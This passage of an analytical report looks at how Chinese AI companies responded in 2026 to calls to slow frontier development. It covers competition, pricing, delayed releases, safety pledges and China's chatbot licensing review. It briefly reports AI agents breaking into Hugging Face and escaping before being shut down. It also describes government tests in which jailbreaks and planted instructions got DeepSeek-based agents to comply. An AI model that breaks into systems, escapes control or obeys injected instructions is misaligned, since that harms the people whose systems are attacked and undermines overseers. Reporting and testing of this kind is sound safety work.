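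The comparison with Hitler attracted most of the attention abroad. On the evening of 15 September, Liu published a note saying he had written the essay to say goodbye to the days when he wrote kernels by hand, not to stress DeepSeek's openness or how unlikeable Anthropic is. He added that he was speaking only for himself. DeepSeek has not adopted his views, according to Arab48's *DeepSeek engineer warns of a monopoly on advanced AI* (2026).

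The next day, some Chinese commentators still presented the essay as a reply to Amodei. The DoNews columnist claims that Liu attacked the American "slowdown consensus", but it was the columnist, not Liu, who wrote that slowing down protects the leader and is suicide for the one chasing. The other reports quote Liu on Anthropic and on the arms race but not on Amodei's proposal, so we should be careful about counting him among its opponents.

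### The argument in steps

Liu was writing a personal essay, so any formal version of his argument is a reconstruction. His reasons seem to fit together like this:

1. People who can use the strongest AI will have a large advantage over those who cannot.
2. If a few companies control it, most people will have only weak AI, and the gap will tend to last.
3. Nobody can rely on Anthropic or OpenAI to offer their best AI openly and cheaply.
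4. DeepSeek makes strong models and publishes them, which makes such control less likely.
5. If Liu stopped working or held DeepSeek back, the other companies would carry on.

He concludes that he should stay at DeepSeek and make its models as good as he can. This conclusion is about his own career, and it is an argument against pacing only if a slowdown would leave companies like Anthropic with the most advanced AI.

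The argument that other companies would carry on applies only if one company slows down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a limit binding every company would remove it. Liu calls the race cruel and self-destructive, so he might even welcome such a limit. He also overlooks what an engineer can do besides working hard or sabotaging the work. More than 1,100 American employees together asked their government for the means to slow everyone down. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic that September and warned that the leading companies were taking enormous risks. His post received more than 150 million views, according to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb* (2026). By Liu's reasoning, Coxon's departure would not slow Anthropic's models, but it did help bring the danger into public debate.

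### Concentration of power as a cost of pacing

Liu's distrust has some basis, since Anthropic bans Chinese developers from its products. Price is a barrier too. Even after DeepSeek raised its prices in August, V4-Pro at peak hours cost less than a twelfth as much as Anthropic's Fable 5. The models are not equally capable, but many people can afford only the cheaper one.

Large American companies also worry about depending on a closed model. Guancha, citing the American news site The Information, reports that Nvidia and Palantir restricted their employees' use of Claude because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, and for up to two years if they trigger a safety warning. Anthropic says it keeps them because a complicated cyberattack may become visible only when it looks at hundreds of requests together. The arms maker Northrop Grumman runs open models on machines with no outside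 connection. Both sides have a point, since customers who run an open model themselves keep their data private, but then no developer is watching for attacks.

Pacing by a few firms could make this kind of dependence worse. If the leading companies agree on safety standards among themselves, they may choose ones that they can easily meet but a newcomer cannot. Arab48 reports that some of Amodei's critics fear this. If companies delay releasing their models but keep using them internally, the gap between their own AI and the public's also grows. Amodei also wants the democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, which to an engineer in Hangzhou means that somebody else will decide what AI he may have. Supporters of pacing should treat these as real drawbacks.

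The best reply is that an unrestrained race could concentrate power even more. If AI begins to do most of the research that improves it, a leader with many more chips might pull away from everyone, and DeepSeek's published models would fall further behind. A speed limit on self-improvement would then do more to prevent a monopoly than open weights could. Embedded evaluators would also let outsiders see what a company keeps to itself, though seeing a model wouldn't let them use it.

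Liu could answer that the reply depends on who sets the limit and whom it binds. A rule that stopped Anthropic and OpenAI as firmly as DeepSeek and let every company publish models below the limit would address most of his fears. Amodei's plan does not offer this, because it combines the slowdown with chip controls meant to keep Chinese companies behind.

### What open and cheap models leave unsolved

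Open publication does little to prevent accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face resulted from how OpenAI's agents behaved, and they would have been no safer if more people had owned copies. Thousands of users would each have to contain an open model, and some would not try. Liu's argument, as reported, is about who benefits from AI that does what its owner wants. Someone could accept all of it and still think that companies should stop before building AI that nobody can control.

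Misuse raises a similar difficulty. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open vs. closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main objection to open models is now safety, whereas it used to complain mostly about stolen intellectual property. The article accepts that criminals and other non-state groups might misuse such models, but argues that this is a reason for the United States and China to embrace open source and work on safeguards together. That might be better than trying to ban open models, but somebody would still have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to publish, and Liu's principle that the most advanced AI should go to everyone allows no exceptions.

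His comparison with the atomic bomb makes this problem worse. If AGI is like the bomb, a monopoly in the wrong hands would be terrible, but few people in 1945 would have wanted to publish the design and sell the parts cheaply. The comparison supports keeping AGI away from a particular owner much better than it supports giving it to everybody. Liu may really think of AI as more like electricity, which is mostly useful and should not be monopolised. That view makes his case for openness more convincing, but it also makes it less obvious why Anthropic's success would be a catastrophe.

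Closed models cause accidents too, and published weights let outsiders look for faults. This is the best defence of Liu here, as it is of Tang Jie's openness at Zhipu. It is a good reason to publish models that are already fairly safe, but publishing weights gives no protection while a company is still training the models.

Cheap access today also doesn't guarantee cheap access later. DeepSeek raised its prices steeply only a month before Liu praised the company for making AI available to all. As ChinaTalk noticed, Liang seems to take it for granted that AGI will be open. But he could change his mind, or Beijing could restrict foreign access to the best Chinese models.

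Liu can fairly say that weights offer more security than a promise. Nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded, and any company with enough machines can sell access to it if DeepSeek charges too much. However, this protects access only to current models. If the strongest AI keeps improving, the models people already have will become the weak ones in Liu's second future. Most people also do not own the machines needed to run a large model, so they would still depend on whoever does.

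### How far two voices go

Chen and Liu both work for DeepSeek, and they may not be typical even of its staff. *Topology of "China AI"*, an insider's account on Substack, estimates that DeepSeek's algorithm group and the core team of Alibaba's Qwen have perhaps 100 to 200 people each, supported by a very large workforce of infrastructure engineers. Chen spoke at a government event that reporters attended for news of DeepSeek. Liu became famous partly because he insulted an American company, and an engineer with milder or more complicated opinions would have attracted less notice.

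In the same account, the speaker complains that Americans dismiss Chinese progress as theft, a habit he or she jokingly calls "American Copeism". Such resentment could affect how engineers receive a proposal to slow down, especially one from Anthropic, which has publicly accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. An engineer who feels insulted may dismiss the company making the proposal and still share some of its worry. At the January summit, before the argument over pacing began, Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, had raised the danger of AI that acts on its own.

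Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, gathered a wider range of views on a trip to most of the leading Chinese labs. His *Notes from inside China's AI Labs* (2026) appears in Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*, a reading list on the company. Such conversations matter because engineers may tell a visitor things they would not post on WeChat.

It is hard to know why the others have stayed silent. Some may agree with the Americans, some may think the danger is exaggerated, and many are probably too busy to write essays. DeepSeek rarely speaks in public as a company, and Liang suspended a funding round because he was annoyed by reports of his remarks to investors. That may have made his employees reluctant to speak publicly. They also saw what happened to Liu, who wrote about losing a craft he loved. Within two days, newspapers in several languages were discussing him and Hitler. The American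 signers were protected by speaking as a group, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their statement within a day. A Chinese engineer who wanted to say something similar would have to consider how both his employer and his government might react.

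## Sixteen model releases in one month: competition inside China

On 7 October 2026 the business newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese companies had released 16 AI models in September, the month Amodei published his first essay. NDTV Profit relayed the figure and took it as a sign that Chinese firms had little interest in pacing. The figure is good evidence of a crowded market, but little evidence of how the companies received his proposal.

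### What Nikkei counted

Nikkei's count covered ten leading companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and the phone and car maker Xiaomi, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It included only newly developed models, not those a company had made by improving somebody else's. Some of the models generate images or speech, so not all 16 were rivals to ChatGPT.

The companies must have started work on most of these models well before Amodei's essay of 12 September. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash two days before it. Many of the others were also "lightweight" models, which are smaller and cheaper to run than a company's best. They included Zhipu's GLM-5.3-FlashX and a MiniMax model that appeared anonymously as "Space Bunny Alpha" on the day Xi Jinping arrived in Washington. A limit on frontier models would probably not affect most of them.

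Two announcements on 22 September are better evidence about pacing. Alibaba said it would develop a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with about 2.4 trillion for its August flagship. Xiaomi broadcast the training of its MiMo-V2.6 live and presented it as a step towards recursive self-improvement, according to Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*, a Vietnamese summary of a South China Morning Post report. Both announcements came ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

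NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counted at least 10 to 12 September launches by five American companies. That is more per company than in China, although NDTV included updates and variants that Nikkei might have left out. The testing site BenchLM, which counts only language models, found 59 American releases from January to September and 39 from eight Chinese companies. The Chinese count rose from two in the first quarter to 17 in the second and 20 in the third. The first-quarter count is so low that it may partly reflect which models the site was tracking, and the later rise is modest.

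### Why a laboratory finds it hard to stand still

A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights helps its competitors. They can study the model's design, run it as often as they like and train their own models on its answers, without the risk of having their accounts blocked. They can also sell access to it, so a start-up can end up competing with a larger company that offers the start-up's own model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tencent's cloud business cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5 percent in June. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Tencent also halved its price for MiniMax's M3.

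New competitors also keep arriving. Fortune (2026) reported that the food-delivery company Meituan had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and claimed to have used only Chinese chips.

Customers have little reason to stay with one developer. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the South China Morning Post that the model does less to keep customers than any other part of an AI service. Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between models, supports her claim. According to OhmyNews, Tencent's Hy4 preview was the most used model there in the first week of September, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had overtaken it a week later. Programmers on OpenRouter switch more readily than most businesses, however, so this example probably exaggerates how fast a company would lose its customers.

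The companies compete most visibly on price. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) listed what developers charged on 10 September. The prices below are per million tokens, for new text that a customer sends (input) and text that the model writes (output). Kimi K3 is a much larger model than V4.1-Flash, so its buyers get more for their money than the table suggests.

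| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak hours | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| MiniMax-M3 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 |

The price difference is greatest for text that the model has recently processed and kept in a cache. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million tokens of such text at off-peak times, and Moonshot charges $0.30. If an agent reread the same 500,000 tokens of code 100 times, the rereading alone would cost $0.15 with DeepSeek and $15 with Moonshot.

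Some analysts speak of a "DeepSeek death zone", according to *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. A company is in the zone if it charges more than DeepSeek for an equally good model, or the same for a worse one. It can get out by cutting prices or building a better model. Many companies choose to build a better model, so low prices at the bottom of the market push them towards the frontier.

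### Is it really a price war?

Discounts were large in the early summer. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Xiaomi cut the price of one model by 99 percent in May, and that ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax and Alibaba announced cuts or promotions in June. But DeepSeek raised its prices steeply in August. V4.1-Flash is about a tenth cheaper than the model it replaced was after that increase, but even its off-peak output costs more than twice what DeepSeek charged before it.

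The average price of Chinese token services has also risen, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.4 yuan for January to August 2026. The figures come from a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and two other bodies, according to United Daily News. Foreign models still cost almost nine times as much as Chinese ones. The three bodies attributed the rise to a shortage of computing power and to business customers moving to the most capable models, which need several times as much of it. Chinese companies can therefore cut the price of individual models while their customers pay more on average.

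A company can charge low prices without selling at a loss. An industry insider told Global Times in June that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the 82.9 percent gross margin that The Information reported for the first seven months of 2026. Zhou points out that such a margin fits the pricing rule Liang had described to investors. The margin leaves out research and salaries, so DeepSeek as a whole may still lose money.

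Moonshot probably has less room to cut prices. The chip distributor Openzeka tested Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia chips. Using those results and the cloud company Runpod's rental price for such chips, Zhou calculates that reading a million tokens and writing a million would cost about $17.70 in rent. Moonshot charges $18 for the same work. Its own costs are surely different, and probably lower, but it could not easily match DeepSeek's prices.

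### Rich rivals, researchers and investors

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for cheap AI with money from their other businesses. Before the 2026 Spring Festival, they and Baidu competed for users of their AI apps by giving away milk tea. The giveaways attracted so many people that tea shops ran out of capacity and servers crashed, according to HK01, a Hong Kong news site. In video generation, ByteDance offered what the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea called "a 99% discount to prevailing market rates". Alibaba can also earn money from a free model by selling the cloud service that runs it. Its cloud and AI business grew 45 percent in the year to the June quarter, according to Soha's *AI Trung Quốc rơi vào “Khủng hoảng thừa”*.

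The same companies also compete for staff. ByteDance and Alibaba were fighting over talent as well as users and hardware, according to Caixin Global (2025). DeepSeek had lost important researchers to Tencent and ByteDance, and in June 2026 it hoped to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of which experiments worked with them, and no rule on model weights can prevent that. Competition for researchers also makes it riskier for a company to slow down alone, because ambitious researchers whose projects are on hold can expect offers from several companies that have not stopped.

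Investors also put pressure on these companies. Moonshot closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion in early October, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit cited. People who buy in at that price need the company to grow a great deal. Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed in Hong Kong, so their share prices react to every launch. When an American government order led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models in June, Zhipu immediately announced an open model and its shares surged, according to Thorbecke's *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*. Tang Jie said that some users would get the model at 5:21, apparently a reference to 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic had received the government's order.

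### Holding Kimi K3 back for three months

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Suppose it had instead held the model back until October so that outsiders could test it and Moonshot could fix the problems they found.

If Moonshot had delayed K3, it would first have lost attention. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max only two weeks after K3, and Bloomberg treated both as proof that Chinese models were close to the American ones. By October, K3 would have been a late entry in a group that also included Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Moonshot would also have been raising money without its best model on the market. It could have shown K3 to investors privately, but they would have had no sales or independent tests to judge it by.

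A delay would also leave a model less time to earn money. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so K3 would probably be its flagship for about half a year. A three-month delay would halve that time, unless Moonshot delayed the next model too. Moonshot might also have to charge less for K3, since Zhipu said in September that its GLM-5.3 Flash did better than the previous version at a tenth of the cost. But K3 was still selling at $15 in September, several weeks after Qwen3.8-Max appeared. This fits the view of the bank UBS, reported by the Hong Kong financial site etnet, that prices hold up better for the most capable models.

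Despite these losses, Moonshot would still have had the model, and its engineers could have used it in their own work. The company would also have freed the chips that serve customers, which would have been of some use. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* recounts that Moonshot once had to admit, a few days after a launch, that its model was painfully slow.

A three-month delay would therefore have hurt Moonshot, mostly because other companies would have released models in the meantime, but it probably wouldn't have been fatal. If every Chinese developer had waited three months, K3 would still have come out two weeks before Qwen3.8-Max. The American models would have been further ahead by then, unless their developers had waited as well.

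### Involution and the campaign against it

The Chinese word *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", describes competition that exhausts everyone and gains them nothing. In business, it means that companies waste resources fighting for market share without becoming more productive. They often sell below cost, as Newsit's *Η Κίνα καλεί την Alibaba και άλλες πλατφόρμες* (2026) explains, and local government subsidies can keep the competition going.

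The central government has been trying to stop this. On 13 February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin and others, and told them to rein in the promotions that feed price wars. The summons came shortly after the milk tea giveaways, so the companies may well have understood the instruction to cover their AI apps. In September a vice minister, Shu Wei, promised to investigate the costs and inspect the prices of firms that engage in "malicious low-price competition", according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). The regulator also plans clearer rules on predatory pricing.

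No public evidence shows that any of this has changed the price of an AI model. Global Times' *China's market regulator intensifies crackdown on 'involutionary' competition* (2026) mentions cars, solar panels and lithium batteries, but not AI. A rule against selling below cost would also be hard to apply to DeepSeek if its margin is anywhere near 83 percent. ByteDance's video discounts look more vulnerable. But Cheng Wenhao, a professor of public management at Tsinghua University, argues that regulators struggle with companies that burn money to win a market, because it is hard to define the offence and prove the harm. Chip shortages and demand for better models have so far done more than the regulator to raise average prices.

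The campaign might help slow AI down, because it gives officials a respectable reason to tell rivals to stop racing, and higher prices would make it easier for a start-up to afford a delay. However, Shu wants companies to compete on quality and efficiency instead of price. For an AI developer, better quality mostly means a more capable model, so a successful campaign might move money from discounts into training.

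Tang Jie of Zhipu has also complained about involution, or pointless internal competition. He seems to object to everybody spending scarce chips and talent on similar products. His "Touch High" plan suggests that he is not calling for restraint, since he wants to leave the scramble for quick income in order to concentrate on AGI. A pact among Chinese companies to avoid duplicating each other's work would address his complaint and could make all of them faster.

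Zhipu also continues to compete. Although it disapproves of involution, it still has to keep its customers while its rivals carry on. It released cheap Flash models in September, and four of its models were among the 20 most used on OpenRouter at the start of that month.

### Delays that did happen

Chinese companies often release models late, so competition does not make delay impossible. The known delays had causes other than safety.

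In 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged the company to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The Information gave another reason that year, reporting that DeepSeek did not want to launch a model without enough computing power to serve it properly. Zhipu released a free version of GLM-4.7 and then had to restrict new sign-ups because demand strained its computers, eWeek's *China’s ‘AI Tigers’ Pounce* reported.

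The largest delays began in November 2026. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, that month. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and that new American limits on chips could push it into 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Since 19 November, foreign data centres have needed an American licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

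Moonshot is more exposed because it trains its models mainly on rented machines abroad. One person told Reuters that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027, and that the gap between major models could grow from six months to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing. A second person said Moonshot had begun to distill Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation.

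Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mostly hinders post-training, which refines a finished model for particular tasks, so it slows the smaller updates first. Losing computing power affects pretraining and therefore the next flagship. Chan expects the gap with the United States to widen for now, but he thinks companies that learn to train on Chinese chips will be harder to hold back later.

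Some models also stay closed. Alibaba usually publishes its models' weights, but it sells access to Qwen 4 without doing so, according to Tom's Hardware. The most likely motive is commercial, since nobody else can then host the model and Alibaba's cloud keeps the customers. Outsiders can't rule out caution about misuse or private pressure from Beijing. Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access, but these would not by themselves explain a decision Alibaba has already made.

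Chips, and to a lesser extent distillation, explain the delays whose causes we know. A company that held back a model for safety might not announce it, particularly if it had shareholders to reassure, so there may be unreported cases. But no Chinese company is known to have said, as an American company has, that its model was not safe enough to release.

The forced delays weaken the claim that a company can't survive being late. DeepSeek recovered from its failed training run and later raised billions. When GLM-5.5 was delayed, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size. But a delay caused by a shortage is easier to survive than a voluntary one, because several competitors face the same shortage and investors can blame Washington.

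Companies could release fewer models without slowing their research. In September, UBS expected developers to become more cautious about releases but to continue intense internal work, including on recursive self-improvement. An agreement that limited only releases would not cover that work.

### American companies under similar pressure

American developers face similar competition. On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. Cheap Chinese models have also forced OpenAI to cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and Anthropic to drop a planned price increase for Sonnet 5, according to The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*.

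Later that month OpenAI nevertheless cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's "safety and alignment standards" in internal tests, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Google at first let only security researchers use its Gemini 4 Argon. These decisions and OpenAI's earlier pauses in training are the best evidence that a company can hold back under strong competition.

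OpenAI had advantages that Zhipu and Moonshot lack. It earned far more, its best models were ahead of any Chinese model, and no other company could sell them. It also had a recent accident to explain to the public and the government, so releasing another unreliable model might have harmed it more than waiting. A Chinese company in the same position would have a stronger reason to wait than any Chinese company has had so far.

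But OpenAI could cancel its flagship without leaving the market, because customers still had Sol and Luna, which it was selling at half the promotional price of their predecessors. Chinese companies also have plenty of cheaper models to sell. The many Flash models in Nikkei's count could bring in money while a developer held back a more dangerous one.

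## Safety commitments and compulsory reviews that Chinese companies have accepted

At least one Chinese company has promised to hold back a model if it is dangerous enough, but none is publicly known to have done so. Companies' safety promises mostly concern severe dangers, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. All of the companies also need official permission before they open a chatbot to the Chinese public, and that review mostly concerns what the model writes about politics and other sensitive subjects.

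### Promises with and without a stopping point

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit without success.

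The signatories promised to set thresholds in advance at which severe risks would be intolerable. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it must not develop or release the model. This rule can stop training as well as release, but each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can force it to keep its promise.

The companies also promised to publish their thresholds by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published safety framework from Zhipu as of June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Until Zhipu publishes its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether one of its models has crossed them, so its promise to stop has had no observable practical effect.

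More Chinese companies signed a domestic text, the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which DeepSeek and sixteen others joined in December 2024. They promised to look for severe threats by red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses), to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal security teams. Singer noted that some of the language is identical to that in the Seoul commitments. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

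However, it has no red lines, so a signatory can test its model, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the promise. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a newer version, in which companies promise to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in high-risk situations. The quoted clause still sets no point at which a company must stop.

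The domestic promise may nevertheless matter more to a Chinese company than the international one. The think tank that announced the domestic promise belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the Alliance. In 2019 and 2020, the Alliance's working groups drew up recommendations and a pledge that Chinese regulators later built on in their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs such a text may reasonably take it as a sign that a law will follow.

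### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the most detailed Chinese proposal for risk thresholds. They published it in July 2025 as the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, an example for developers to adopt. The idea of such thresholds goes back at least to 2024, when *Towards AI-45° Law* proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for extreme risks. The paper presented yellow lines as a complement to the policies of companies such as Anthropic.

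Under the framework, a model that stays below the yellow line needs only routine precautions. As a model approaches the yellow line, its developer should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions on further development or public release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. One red line for biology is a model that makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. Developers are supposed to check for this with standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

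The framework does contain a threshold, but the word "can" allows companies to continue after crossing it, and they are free to ignore the whole document. A multiple-choice biology test also measures only indirectly whether a model would help a real attacker. Somebody has to decide which score counts as crossing the threshold, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to set it high.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the method to a range of leading models across seven areas of risk. It found that no model had crossed a red line, and that none had crossed even the yellow line for offensive cyber operations or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds.

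These results predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and American companies restricted models because of their hacking skills. A reassuring result for cyber operations in mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Developers would have to repeat the tests for every major model, and the lines would be most useful for models that have not been built yet.

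### Zhipu's framework for open models

In November 2026, Zhipu and Concordia AI published a companion document for open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the problem that many precautions in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework assume the developer can limit who uses a model, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company can do none of these things once it has published the model's weights.

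They adopt the red and yellow lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but add a wider margin of safety for open models. The developer of an open model cannot limit a dangerous skill to vetted users, so it should treat a lower level of that skill as a reason for alarm. They set the margin by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope with the harm.

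Three of the eight contributors to the paper work at Zhipu, and the paper acknowledges problems with the company's own business model. A malicious user can train away the safeguards, including any that Tang hopes to build into the model, and pass the altered copy on to many others. Well-meaning users may also weaken the safeguards by accident, because even training on harmless data can have this effect. If Zhipu later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

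Tse and colleagues describe benefits of openness besides outside scrutiny and privacy, such as letting people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. They expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This is a fair point about today's largest models, but smaller models tend to gain the same abilities later.

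They leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it does, but they say they will add it if evidence appears. One can doubt this judgment, since OpenAI could shut down its own agents after they escaped, but nobody could have stopped agents running on copies of an open model in a hundred different places. However, nobody has yet shown such a case.

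Although the document is guidance for developers in general, it is the closest thing to a published safety framework with Zhipu's name on it, and outsiders can use it to hold the company to account. When Zhipu releases its delayed GLM-5.5, they can ask which tests the company ran, where it set the yellow line and how much extra margin it allowed for publishing the weights.

### What outside assessors have found

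The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, in the summer of 2026. Seven outside experts, including the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, assessed 37 indicators in six areas using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. They averaged their marks on the American scale, which runs from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The table gives the grades in four of the areas for the three Chinese companies and three American ones.

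| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |

Zhipu and DeepSeek had each received a D in the previous edition. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model would help an attacker, and outside checks before release. None of the three had published a safety framework.

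Zhipu and Alibaba did much better on current harms, where they were rated one step below OpenAI and ahead of Meta. This area includes standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, as well as privacy and the marking of AI-generated content. Chinese law requires companies to work on most of these. The reviewers thought the three companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation and showed little safety leadership by the companies themselves. They described leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

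The index partly measures how much a company publishes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies, including Zhipu, answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a poor grade, and would be of little help to a rival that wanted proof before slowing down. The institute's campaigning may make its reviewers strict, but they were strict with every company, and the best grade for existential safety was a D+. The index does not cover Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or ByteDance.

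American companies have also set a poor example on voluntary promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A Chinese founder could fairly object to signing a pledge that the companies that came up with it are abandoning.

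DeepSeek publishes the least about safety of the Chinese companies in the index. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, The Economist wrote that the accompanying documents "do not mention safeguards at all", in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *Why DeepSeek’s new model has been met with a shrug*. The magazine contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public because of the model's hacking abilities. It worried that Chinese companies might not show the same restraint if they caught up.

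The lack of safety tests in a technical report doesn't prove that DeepSeek ran none. The company had published some in September 2025, in its Nature paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek rated R1 by itself as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when combined with a separate system that filters risky conversations. The second rating applies only to DeepSeek's own service, where the filter runs. DeepSeek described its safety work in a scientific journal, yet left the subject out when it later released a much stronger model.

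The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the security of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The testers sent openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into ignoring its rules. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The testers also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read during a task. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average twelve times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models.

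The agency had a political interest in the result, and DeepSeek has since replaced the model, but the difference in the first test is too large for bias alone to explain. A shortage of computing power is one likely cause. Industry observers told Euronews that many Chinese laboratories lack the resources for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*).

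### How a chatbot gets permission

The compulsory review is much more exact than any of the promises. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot. A technical standard of 2024, which the national cybersecurity standards committee has since developed into a full national standard, lays down how to do the assessment. The process runs roughly as follows:

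1. The company checks its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Afterwards, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96 percent must be acceptable.
2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk.
3. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
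4. It tests refusals with two more sets of questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.
5. It sends the results, the keywords and the test questions to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose officials can try out the model themselves.
6. The national office reviews the application. If it approves, it publishes the name of the service and a registration number.

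The first group of risks is violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. The others are discrimination, commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The rule against refusing too much is meant to stop a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

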